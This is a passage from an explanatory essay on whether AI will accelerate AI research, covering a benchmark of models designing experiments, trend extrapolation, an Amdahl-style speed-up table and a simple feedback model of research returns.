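*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested one part of this work, the choice of experiments. On eight open-ended AI research tasks, models designed experiments, a fixed coding agent ran them, and the models drew conclusions from the results. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental compute as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 recruited experts. Since new chip capacity grows 2.5-fold a year, that advantage equals about 11 months of that growth.

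The same efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Extrapolating this trend backwards implies that models matched the best human attempts around the middle of 2026. Extrapolating it a year forwards from October gives an efficiency 37 times that of the best human attempts, but the record is less than a year long and covers eight tasks. The earlier calculations on short series suggest that such a forecast could be far off.

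Even a correct forecast would not mean that research goes 37 times as fast. If a share f of research time shrinks with better experiments and the rest stays the same, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

where s is the speed-up of the part that improves. The table assumes that experimental efficiency translates fully into saved time.

| Share of research time affected | Efficiency of 2.3 | Efficiency of 37 | Unlimited efficiency |
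|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.4 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 75% | 1.7 | 3.7 | 4 |
| 90% | 2.0 | 8.0 | 10 |

AI might not change how long large training runs take, which can be months, the supply of chips, or the time people need to check results. These limits may move as AI takes over more of the work, but how much of the work AI can affect soon matters more than how well it does that work.

Another reason to expect a bottleneck is that improvements tend to get harder to find. Goff cites research showing that Moore's law held steady only because chipmakers kept increasing their research effort. Faster AI research might likewise be needed just to keep the current AI trend steady.

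A simple model combines these effects. Let A be the efficiency of AI software and I the cumulative amount of research, with

A = I^r

This has the same form as Wright's law, with research in place of production. If AI does all the research, the number of chips is fixed, and the pace of research is proportional to A, each doubling of A takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. If r is 1.5, each doubling takes about 21% less time than the last, and progress accelerates. If r is 1, progress is exponential. If r is 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer, and the feedback fades even though AI does all the research.

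The available data don't show whether r is above 1. Companies have been adding researchers, chips and AI tools at the same time, much as solar production grew along with everything else that might have lowered the cost of solar power. Nobody has an equivalent of the wartime data, in which one of these inputs changed sharply while the others did not.

METR's assessment of Anthropic suggests that the feedback is already bending the trend upwards, though OpenAI expects other bottlenecks to hold back its own progress. It is well established that AI speeds up some research tasks, and it has probably sped up overall progress. Whether the acceleration continues depends on r and the supply of chips, and a forecaster can't learn either by extending the capability trend.
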